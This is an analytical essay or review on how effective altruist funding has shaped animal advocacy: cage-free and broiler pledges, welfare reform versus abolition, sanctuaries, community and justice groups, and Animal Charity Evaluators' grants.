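The campaigns have also changed what companies do. About two fifths of American laying hens lived outside cages in 2024, up from just over a tenth in 2016. State laws, such as California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, account for part of the increase. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run cage-free campaigns, says companies have fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges that have come due. That figure relies heavily on companies' own reports and gives a small hotel group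 the same weight as a supermarket chain.

Pledges on broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, have gone much worse. Standard breeds grow so fast that many birds become lame, so companies pledged to switch to slower-growing ones. These birds eat more feed for each kilogram of meat and take up shed space for longer. Very few American companies had switched by 2024, the deadline in many of the original pledges. Predictions about broiler campaigns based on the record on eggs will probably be too optimistic.

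### Do reforms make people more comfortable eating animals?

It is at least plausible that these campaigns prop up factory farming. Faunalytics' *Nonhuman Animal Rights, Alternative Food Systems, And The Non-Profit Industrial Complex* summarises an abolitionist paper whose author thinks that "higher welfare" labels put consumers at ease and may lead them to buy more. The author adds that serious welfare problems persist on farms with humane certification. If so, an advocacy group that approves the label is reassuring customers about conditions that it would condemn elsewhere. But the claim about how consumers might respond still needs to be tested.

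In *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms on Animal Farming Opposition* (2022), Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to read different material, then asked for their views on animal farming. Reading about welfare reforms made no clear difference to opposition, compared with reading about something unrelated. This is evidence against a large, immediate drop in opposition, but it is much weaker evidence about how shoppers are affected by seeing a reassuring label every week for ten years. The researchers also measured only opinions, not purchases.

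Prices probably push consumption the other way. From 2015, California required all fresh eggs sold in the state to come from hens given more space. In *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California* (2018), Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that by July 2016 the state had about 35 per cent fewer laying hens than it would have had without the rules. Shoppers paid about a third more for eggs at first, though the difference later shrank to about 9 per cent. Eggs from other states filled much of the gap, so the number of hens fell by far less nationally than in California. Still, higher prices give people a reason to buy fewer eggs, so a reform would raise total consumption only if it reassured consumers enough to outweigh the price increase.

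Novogratz observed that far more animals suffer on farms now than fifty years ago and concluded that the old approach was not working. Gruen agreed. One of the book's contributors makes a similar argument, pointing out that consumption grew during years when EA funders gave more than $144 million to animal welfare. But the world's population and income also grew, and both would have increased the demand for meat with or without welfare campaigns. The big corporate campaigns also began only after most of the fifty years had passed. To show that the reforms caused the increase, or even that they failed, a critic would have to estimate how many animals farmers would be raising without them.

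### What could the money and effort have achieved instead?

Heath also complains that cage-free campaigns have consumed "enormous time and resources" and drawn attention away from egg-free food. The first claim is true, but the second assumes that the same donors and activists would otherwise have supported egg-free food. Some might have, but others gave because a campaign could show them a signed pledge, and would have given to a different cause or kept their money.

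Defenders of reform reply that the campaigns help hens alive today and also strengthen advocates for later campaigns. An organisation that has won a campaign against a fast-food chain has trained staff, experienced volunteers and a credible threat to use against the next company. There is some sign that the industry takes this threat seriously. Faunalytics' *The Animal Agriculture Industry’s Perspective On Advocates & Cage-Free Reforms* reviewed a small sample of industry publications and found that concern about advocates had grown over 10 to 15 years, especially over cage-free reforms. This is weak evidence that the campaigns endanger factory farming, because producers would complain about an expensive change of housing even if they expected to survive it, and the largest might benefit if smaller rivals could not afford the new sheds.

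Effective altruists also say that they are in no position to replace the social system, even if replacing it would be good. Pettigrew thinks this reply fails by their own standards. They recommend whatever has the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A project that will almost certainly fail can still have the highest expected value. Longtermist effective altruists already accept this, since they fund work that may raise the chance of a good distant future by a tiny amount.

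A rough calculation shows how small the chance could be. At the low end of the estimate for corporate campaigns, $1 million improves 9 million years of chicken life. Suppose improving a year of a chicken's life does a twentieth as much good as sparing a hen that year of farming. The campaign then does as much good as sparing 450,000 hen-years. The world has roughly eight billion laying hens, so a movement that ended egg farming ten years early would spare about 80 billion hen-years. Giving the $1 million to that movement would do more good if the money raised its chance of success by more than about one in 180,000.

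Nobody knows whether a given donation would raise the chance by one in 50,000 or one in 5 million. Pettigrew doubts that the evidence determines a single correct probability, and he thinks reformers and revolutionaries can rationally choose different ones. He acknowledges that revolutions can make life far worse for the worst off, but a very long human future might also turn out terribly. He suggests that effective altruists study the communes and other small communities where radicals have tried out their ideas.

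His argument shows that systemic change shouldn't be dismissed as too unlikely, but it doesn't especially favor Gruen's version. Cultured meat is also a long shot that could end factory farming, and EA funders have backed it for years despite objections like Abrell's. The funders can make at least a rough estimate of the odds for a technology with known costs and technical obstacles. They would have little basis for such an estimate with Gruen's movement, which has no blueprint, and she would probably regard the calculation as part of the problem.

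### Francione's case against both sides

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, reviewed the book in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*. He thinks its contributors have the same fault as the charities they attack. Since the 1990s he has argued for the abolition of all animal use, with veganism as the least anyone owes animals. He calls the dominant approach "new welfarism", in which groups use the language of animal rights but campaign for more humane treatment. He traces it to Peter Singer and says effective altruism only directed more money to it.

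Francione's main argument is that the law treats animals as property and protecting them costs their owners money, so owners will protect them only as far as it pays to do so. He says that after two centuries of welfare laws, people use more animals, in more horrific ways, than ever before. In his view, animals need one right, the right not to be property. California's egg rules are a difficulty for his argument because they made producers bear costs that few had chosen. He could answer that shoppers ended up paying much of the cost and that the hens were still property.

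Francione accepts much of the book. He agrees that the large charities concentrate too narrowly on factory farming, lack diversity and neglect local and indigenous advocates, and he calls the sexism in the movement shocking. But these problems are older than EA, and he says he was criticising PETA's sexist campaigns in 1989 and 1990. He is disturbed that so few of the contributors call for abolition. He finds only one essay that recognises how important the choice between reform and abolition is. He complains that another repeats his economic criticism of welfare reform and then asks for better reforms. That essay is almost certainly the "Stockholm Syndrome" chapter, the only one of the seventeen with more than one author. To him, a feminist or anti-racist group that does not treat veganism as a moral imperative is another reformist group, and he can't feel very sorry if it gets no funding.

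His alternative is vegan education by volunteers, who run market stalls, hand out food and hold local meetings. He calculates that if each of the world's estimated 90 million vegans persuaded one person a year, and every convert did the same, the world would be vegan in about seven years. He admits this is unlikely. The calculation also assumes that nobody ever gives up, and attempts to persuade individuals have such a poor record that even the first doubling is hard to believe.

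Francione's volunteers need hardly any money. He gave PETA free legal advice until the mid-1990s, and he thinks it achieved more when it worked from its founders' apartment than after it became a multimillion-dollar organisation. He is therefore impatient with a book about who receives grants, and describes most of its essays as "just complaints about not getting funding".

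## What have sanctuaries, community groups and justice work lost?

Grants can decide whether a sanctuary takes in another cow or a community group can rent a hall for cooking classes, so complaints about funding matter even if Francione is tired of them. Several contributors who run such groups say they have lost money and respect because of EA. Whether animals are worse off as a result depends on what the groups achieve and on what donors did with the money instead.

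### The case for sanctuaries

Kathy Stevens, who founded Catskill Animal Sanctuary in New York State, thinks people change when they meet animals. The sanctuary's essay *Animals as Partners in Our Work for a Vegan World*, which makes much the same argument as her chapter, is a reply to effective altruists who ask how many vegan leaflets the lifetime cost of a cow would buy. The sanctuary concedes that a cow is expensive, but Tucker, a 2,500-pound survivor of the dairy industry, can meet thousands of visitors in a season, and some of them sign up for free vegan mentoring before they leave. Catskill says 93 per cent of its non-vegan visitors intend to cut down on animal products or give them up. Of those who answer a second survey six months later, 92 per cent say they have succeeded.

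These percentages are weak evidence. People who choose to visit a sanctuary may already be thinking about their diet, and visitors who didn't change their diet have little reason to answer a second survey. "Reducing" could mean eating one fewer burger a month. The surveys had no comparison group. Catskill also says that nearly 85 per cent of vegans lapse within a year.

ACE has been friendlier to sanctuaries than its critics suggest. Jon Bockman, then its director, had run a wildlife rehabilitation centre. Bockman (2015) wrote in *The Value of Sanctuaries, and How to Maximize Their Impact* that sanctuaries show people what farmed animals are like as individuals. He thought they did most of their good by persuading visitors to stop eating animals, and he advised sanctuaries to put education first and find adopters for some of the animals they rescued. He worried that direct care can absorb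 any amount of money because requests for rescue never stop. When a reader asked which sanctuary to support, Bockman said ACE had not reviewed any in depth.

Bockman's figures allow a rough test of Stevens's argument. He estimated that a new vegetarian spares 28 land animals a year, or 8 if other people buy more meat as prices fall. Suppose a sanctuary spends $500,000 on a season with 10,000 visitors, and the visit leads one in a hundred to become vegetarian for ten years. That would spare 8,000 animals. On the low estimate for corporate campaigns used earlier, which values improving a year of a chicken's life at a twentieth of sparing one, $500,000 does as much good as sparing 225,000 chicken-years. Even if each animal spared counts as a full year, more than a quarter of the visitors would have to become vegetarian for ten years for the sanctuary to match the campaign.

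This leaves out the help that sanctuaries give to other advocates. Animal Charity Evaluators calls them "an essential part of the animal advocacy ecosystem", and Bockman acknowledged that ACE and several of its top charities used sanctuaries' pictures or video. Those charities were getting something valuable that other donors had paid for. This doesn't show that every sanctuary needs more money, because a movement that needs sanctuaries may already have enough of them. But an evaluator that credits a campaign with persuading people should give some of the credit to the sanctuary that cared for the animals the campaign showed.

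In their introduction, the editors object that funders treat care as a mere means to other ends when they support it only for its indirect benefits. Stevens's defence of sanctuaries partly relies on such benefits, because she offers her visitor figures as proof of effectiveness. She also argues that individual lives have value whatever they lead to, and asks whether anyone would sacrifice puppies or children to produce more leaflets. Richard Yetter Chappell replies that a donor who pays for a rescue also leaves other animals to suffer, probably many more of them.

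### Singer's mother, Esther and Fred

Pettigrew reports that Krista Hiddema's chapter defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who lived as a companion animal. The money reportedly bought a CT scanner big enough for a full-grown pig, which Esther's supporters gave to a veterinary college in Ontario so that other large animals could benefit. Rachel McCrystal of Woodstock Farm Sanctuary writes about Fred, a goat who escaped and came back to let other animals out. She would have given him a home "in a second", at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars over his life.

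Adams's defence of Singer's spending on his mother could support both of them. She thinks a relationship gives someone a reason to act that isn't weighed on the same scale as the needs of strangers.

In his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Pettigrew answers that the reasons compete whether or not anyone weighs them, because the money can be spent only once. Partiality does not remove the problem. By his figures, £200,000 could pay for a mother's nursing care or prevent fifty children's deaths. A son who gave his mother's interests ten times the weight of a stranger's would still have to weigh her care against the equivalent of five children's lives. But £200,000 is the full price of average care. If the choice were between an adequate home and a better one, less money would be at stake and the son's decision to pay for the better home would be easier to defend.

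Pettigrew also rejects the claim, made by pattrice jones among others, that calculation makes people callous. The effective altruists he knows react strongly to suffering, including that of people they will never meet. Adams describes Singer as trying to take a view from nowhere, and Pettigrew suggests that many effective altruists are trying to take "the view from everywhere".

The ethics of care gives sanctuaries a stronger claim to money for the animals they already house than for new rescues. McCrystal has taken responsibility for the goats at Woodstock, who would suffer if she ran out of money. A donor who has supported them for years shares some of that responsibility and shouldn't stop without warning. Neither McCrystal nor the donor has yet made a commitment to a goat at a distant auction. Adams could say that meeting the goat, or learning his name, creates a commitment. But then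 help would go to animals who happen to escape in front of a camera, and a hen in a shed of 50,000 has almost no chance of being one of them.

### Who can judge community work?

Brenda Sanders argues that only someone who understands how activism works in Black communities can judge whether hers succeeds. She doubts that anyone will find an equation linking attendance at a vegan festival to the number of animals saved. But she follows people through her classes, workshops and festivals, and thinks she learns more this way than outsiders learn from brief campaigns. She calls refusing to fund a Black activist's work in Black communities "racist, plain and simple".

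Weltman can't tell whether Sanders rejects effectiveness as the test of a grant or accepts it and thinks funders have underestimated her, because she never makes clear how effective she thinks her work is. If she rejects the test, better records won't resolve the dispute. If she accepts it, her attendance records are a good start, and a follow-up survey of what people buy would help her case. A funder who turned her down without asking for such records would have made a mistake by EA's own standards.

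Local knowledge can correct an estimate. Sanders and Simone de Lima point out that meat substitutes cost too much for many of the people they work with, who may live far from any shop that sells them. Pettigrew accepts this, but not the stronger claim that belonging to a community makes outside evidence of effectiveness unnecessary. Even people living through social change often can't see what is causing it.

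De Lima objects that the head offices of international charities increasingly set the goals and measures of success for their branches in Brazil, with little understanding of local history and politics. The distribution of money makes this plausible. Laura Driscoll's *State of the Movement 2024* (2025) reports a survey of 211 organisations that work for animals farmed or caught for food. They spent about $14 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, of which organisations based in Northern America spent $9.8 million and local ones $2.9 million. The survey was in English and only ten organisations from the region replied, so it probably missed a good deal of local work. Foreign funders also do not always direct how their money is used.

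The philosopher Matthew Halteman makes the proposal that effective altruists could most easily adopt. He wants funders to invest in Black vegan advocacy, universities and religious communities, because these are neglected and could have a large effect. He thinks arguments alone seldom change people's diets and often make them defend the habits under attack. People are more open to veganism when it is already a normal part of a place they belong to. A large gift could help a university set up a centre that links its existing courses, student clubs and dining halls. Halteman gives no estimate of what such a centre would achieve per dollar, but EA funders have paid for cultured meat research whose results were at least as uncertain.

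### Do the losses outweigh the gains?

Chappell mainly objects that the book describes losses to activists without comparing them with gains to anyone else. He says the word "trade-off" does not appear in it. He argues that groups that lost grants to more effective ones would make the same complaints even if EA were doing everything right.

He is right that the complaints can't show that the money was badly spent, but they also can't show that it was well spent, since groups would complain just as much if funders had chosen badly. Settling the question would require comparing what a particular group would have done with a grant to what the recipient did with it, and neither side does this.

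Halteman objected to how Chappell had quoted him. Chappell had him saying that it is "morally ill-advised" to put tens of millions of dollars into technological long shots while neglecting injustices that harm people now, but in the chapter the sentence begins "One might object that". Halteman replied that he had been exploring the objection, and that he had said on the preceding pages that reasonable people might disagree and that future generations' interests count too. Chappell apologised and deleted the passage. Another reader pointed out that Halteman goes on to support the objection for several paragraphs, so the misreading was understandable. Halteman admitted that he was a little confused about what the essay was doing. He wanted both EA and grassroots work to flourish, and hoped that EA money could help grassroots groups grow.

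That hope is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget, but the total amount of animal funding has not stayed fixed. Chappell himself would like more work on when funders should spread their money across several strategies in case their best estimates are wrong.

### Did effective altruists take the money?

EA could have harmed these groups by persuading their donors to leave, by bringing in new donors who gave elsewhere, or by leading them to change their work to win grants. Only the first would leave a group with less money than before.

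The evidence that donors left is mostly testimony. Activists at the Miami meeting said they had lost significant funding, and according to Catskill's essay, some of the movement's largest funders were turning from sanctuaries to cultured meat, protest groups and billboards, but neither account gives a sum.

Garrett Broad, a communication scholar, studied effective animal advocacy from 2016 to 2018 through focus groups with 19 effective altruists and interviews with about 25 other people, nearly all of them in the United States. He summarised the work for a general audience in *Effective Altruism, Meet Animal Protection* (2019). He found that the new money for effective animal advocacy came from effective altruists who had never given to animals, from animal advocates who had given elsewhere or not at all, and from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Other animal groups could have lost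 money when their donors switched, but much of the remaining money was probably new to the cause. Broad also concluded that EA's methods favoured professional organisations over radical grassroots ones. One focus group member, Sam Bankman-Fried, feared that provocative protest could damage the whole movement. Most of Broad's informants were insiders, and he did not examine the accounts of groups that said they had lost out.

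EA's share of the money grew quickly. Leah Edgerton said in *Strategic Considerations for Effective Animal Advocacy* that ACE moved just under $150,000 to its top charities in 2014. By 2018, ACE, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism's animal fund together influenced about $40 million. Farmed Animal Funders, a network of donors, estimated the whole farmed animal movement's funding at about $200 million in 2020, growing by at least 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent annual growth, the 2018 total would have been about $165 million and EA's share roughly a quarter.

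There seems to be no published share for any later year. The organisations in Driscoll's survey spent $259.6 million on animals in the food system, but she did not ask who had funded them. Other reports each cover only part of EA's giving. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026), for instance, lists $2.5 million in animal grants to 21 recipients.

Direct care (sanctuaries, veterinary care and rescue) received $8.7 million, or 3 per cent of the reported spending in Driscoll's figures, compared with $29.3 million for corporate welfare work. But the sixteen largest organisations reported only $671,440 of direct care in total, so some big sanctuaries may not have answered the survey, or may have counted their work as education. One year's figures also can't show whether direct care's share has declined. In *State of the Movement 2026* (2026), Stray Dog Institute invites farm sanctuaries to take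 part in the next survey, with results due by the end of the year.

A record of sanctuaries' income before and after EA money arrived would settle the matter. Nobody appears to have compiled one, though American charities' tax filings would make it possible. Sanctuaries can also raise money from people who have never heard of EA. Giving Compass' *Animal Grantmakers 25th Anniversary Report* puts American spending on animal protection at $7.4 billion in 2022, up from $2.8 billion in 2006, with only about 2 per cent of it going to farmed animals. A sanctuary that lost a vegan philanthropist might have replaced the money with small gifts from dog lovers, or it might have stopped taking in new animals.

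There is better evidence that some new money bypassed sanctuaries, since funders say so openly. Stray Dog Institute's *Farmed Animal Advocacy Grants with Strategic Support* excludes direct animal care from its grants of up to $25,000. A funder can make that exclusion without being committed to EA. A small funder, for example, may not want to share the cost of keeping a cow for the next fifteen years.

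The most useful evidence on groups changing their missions comes from 34 anonymous interviews with fundraisers at farmed animal groups, in a study Stray Dog Institute ran with the philosopher Vera Flocke. According to Faunalytics' *Funding Practices In Farmed Animal Advocacy*, more than seven in ten had at some point found a funder's influence constraining or coercive. Most often they felt pressure to move away from the work they thought most necessary. Only one in four from the global South said that power dynamics had not substantially affected their work, compared with half of those from the North. Some described pressure to adopt northern strategies that might not suit their countries, a complaint very close to de Lima's.

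The interviews covered funders in general, so they don't show that effective altruists are worse than other funders. The sample was small and leaned towards larger groups. A funder might reply that changing a charity's priorities is sometimes the purpose of a grant. If a group drops leafleting for something that works, animals benefit, even if its staff resent the pressure.

### Who gets ACE's Movement Grants?

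ACE's Movement Grants have gone to a much wider range of groups than the short list of recommended charities that its critics usually discuss. The programme paid out $6.3 million between 2018 and March 2025, according to ACE's *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics*. ACE estimated that recipients would not have received $0.84 million of the latest $1.2 million without the programme. This estimate covers what recipients gained but doesn't measure whether other groups lost donors.

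Some of the money went to the kind of work the book says EA neglects, and even to one of its authors. Christopher Sebastian, whose chapter accuses EA of supporting a racist system, received $65,000 in three grants between 2019 and 2021. ACE's *Past Movement Grants* also lists the following:

| Recipient | Total |
|---|---|
| Encompass, which worked for racial equity in animal advocacy | $145,000 |
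| Food Empowerment Project, a vegan food justice group | $110,000 |
| Aph Ko, a writer on race and animals | $40,000 |
| Black Veg Society | $30,000 |
| Thrive Baltimore, a community centre in the city where Sanders works | $30,000 |
| Black VegFest | $10,000 |

Together with Sebastian's grants, these come to $430,000, about 7 per cent of the $6.3 million. Animal Place, a Californian sanctuary, received $10,000 in 2019. The grants show that EA-aligned funders sometimes support such work, but they don't refute Sebastian's argument. A critic who has received a funder's money may also understand that funder better than most people do.

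This support seems to have faded. ACE's *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients* (2026) describes $1,315,279 in grants to 25 projects, chosen from 447 expressions of interest. None of the grants is for a sanctuary or for vegan outreach in American communities. The largest include $150,000 for research and policy on urban wild animals at New York University and $120,000 for a cage-free programme in three Gulf states. Much of the money goes to Africa and Asia, where few advocates work, so ACE has not simply turned to rich, established charities. But several of the projects there promote cage-free farming, which de Lima might regard as another standard set from abroad.

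Meanwhile, some effective altruists have complained that ACE cares too much about diversity and justice. Broad met people in the movement who dismissed diversity work as a distraction with no evidence behind it. The complaint intensified over Anima International, a European group that campaigns against factory farming. In its *2020 Guide to Giving* (2020), ACE named Anima a top charity and praised it for addressing a "lack of diversity and equity" in the movement. The following year, an anonymous critic within EA accused ACE of pulling out of a conference linked to Anima because of a staff member's comments on racial justice, and then marking down the group's culture in a review. The critic thought ACE was letting politics interfere with the search for charities that help the most animals.
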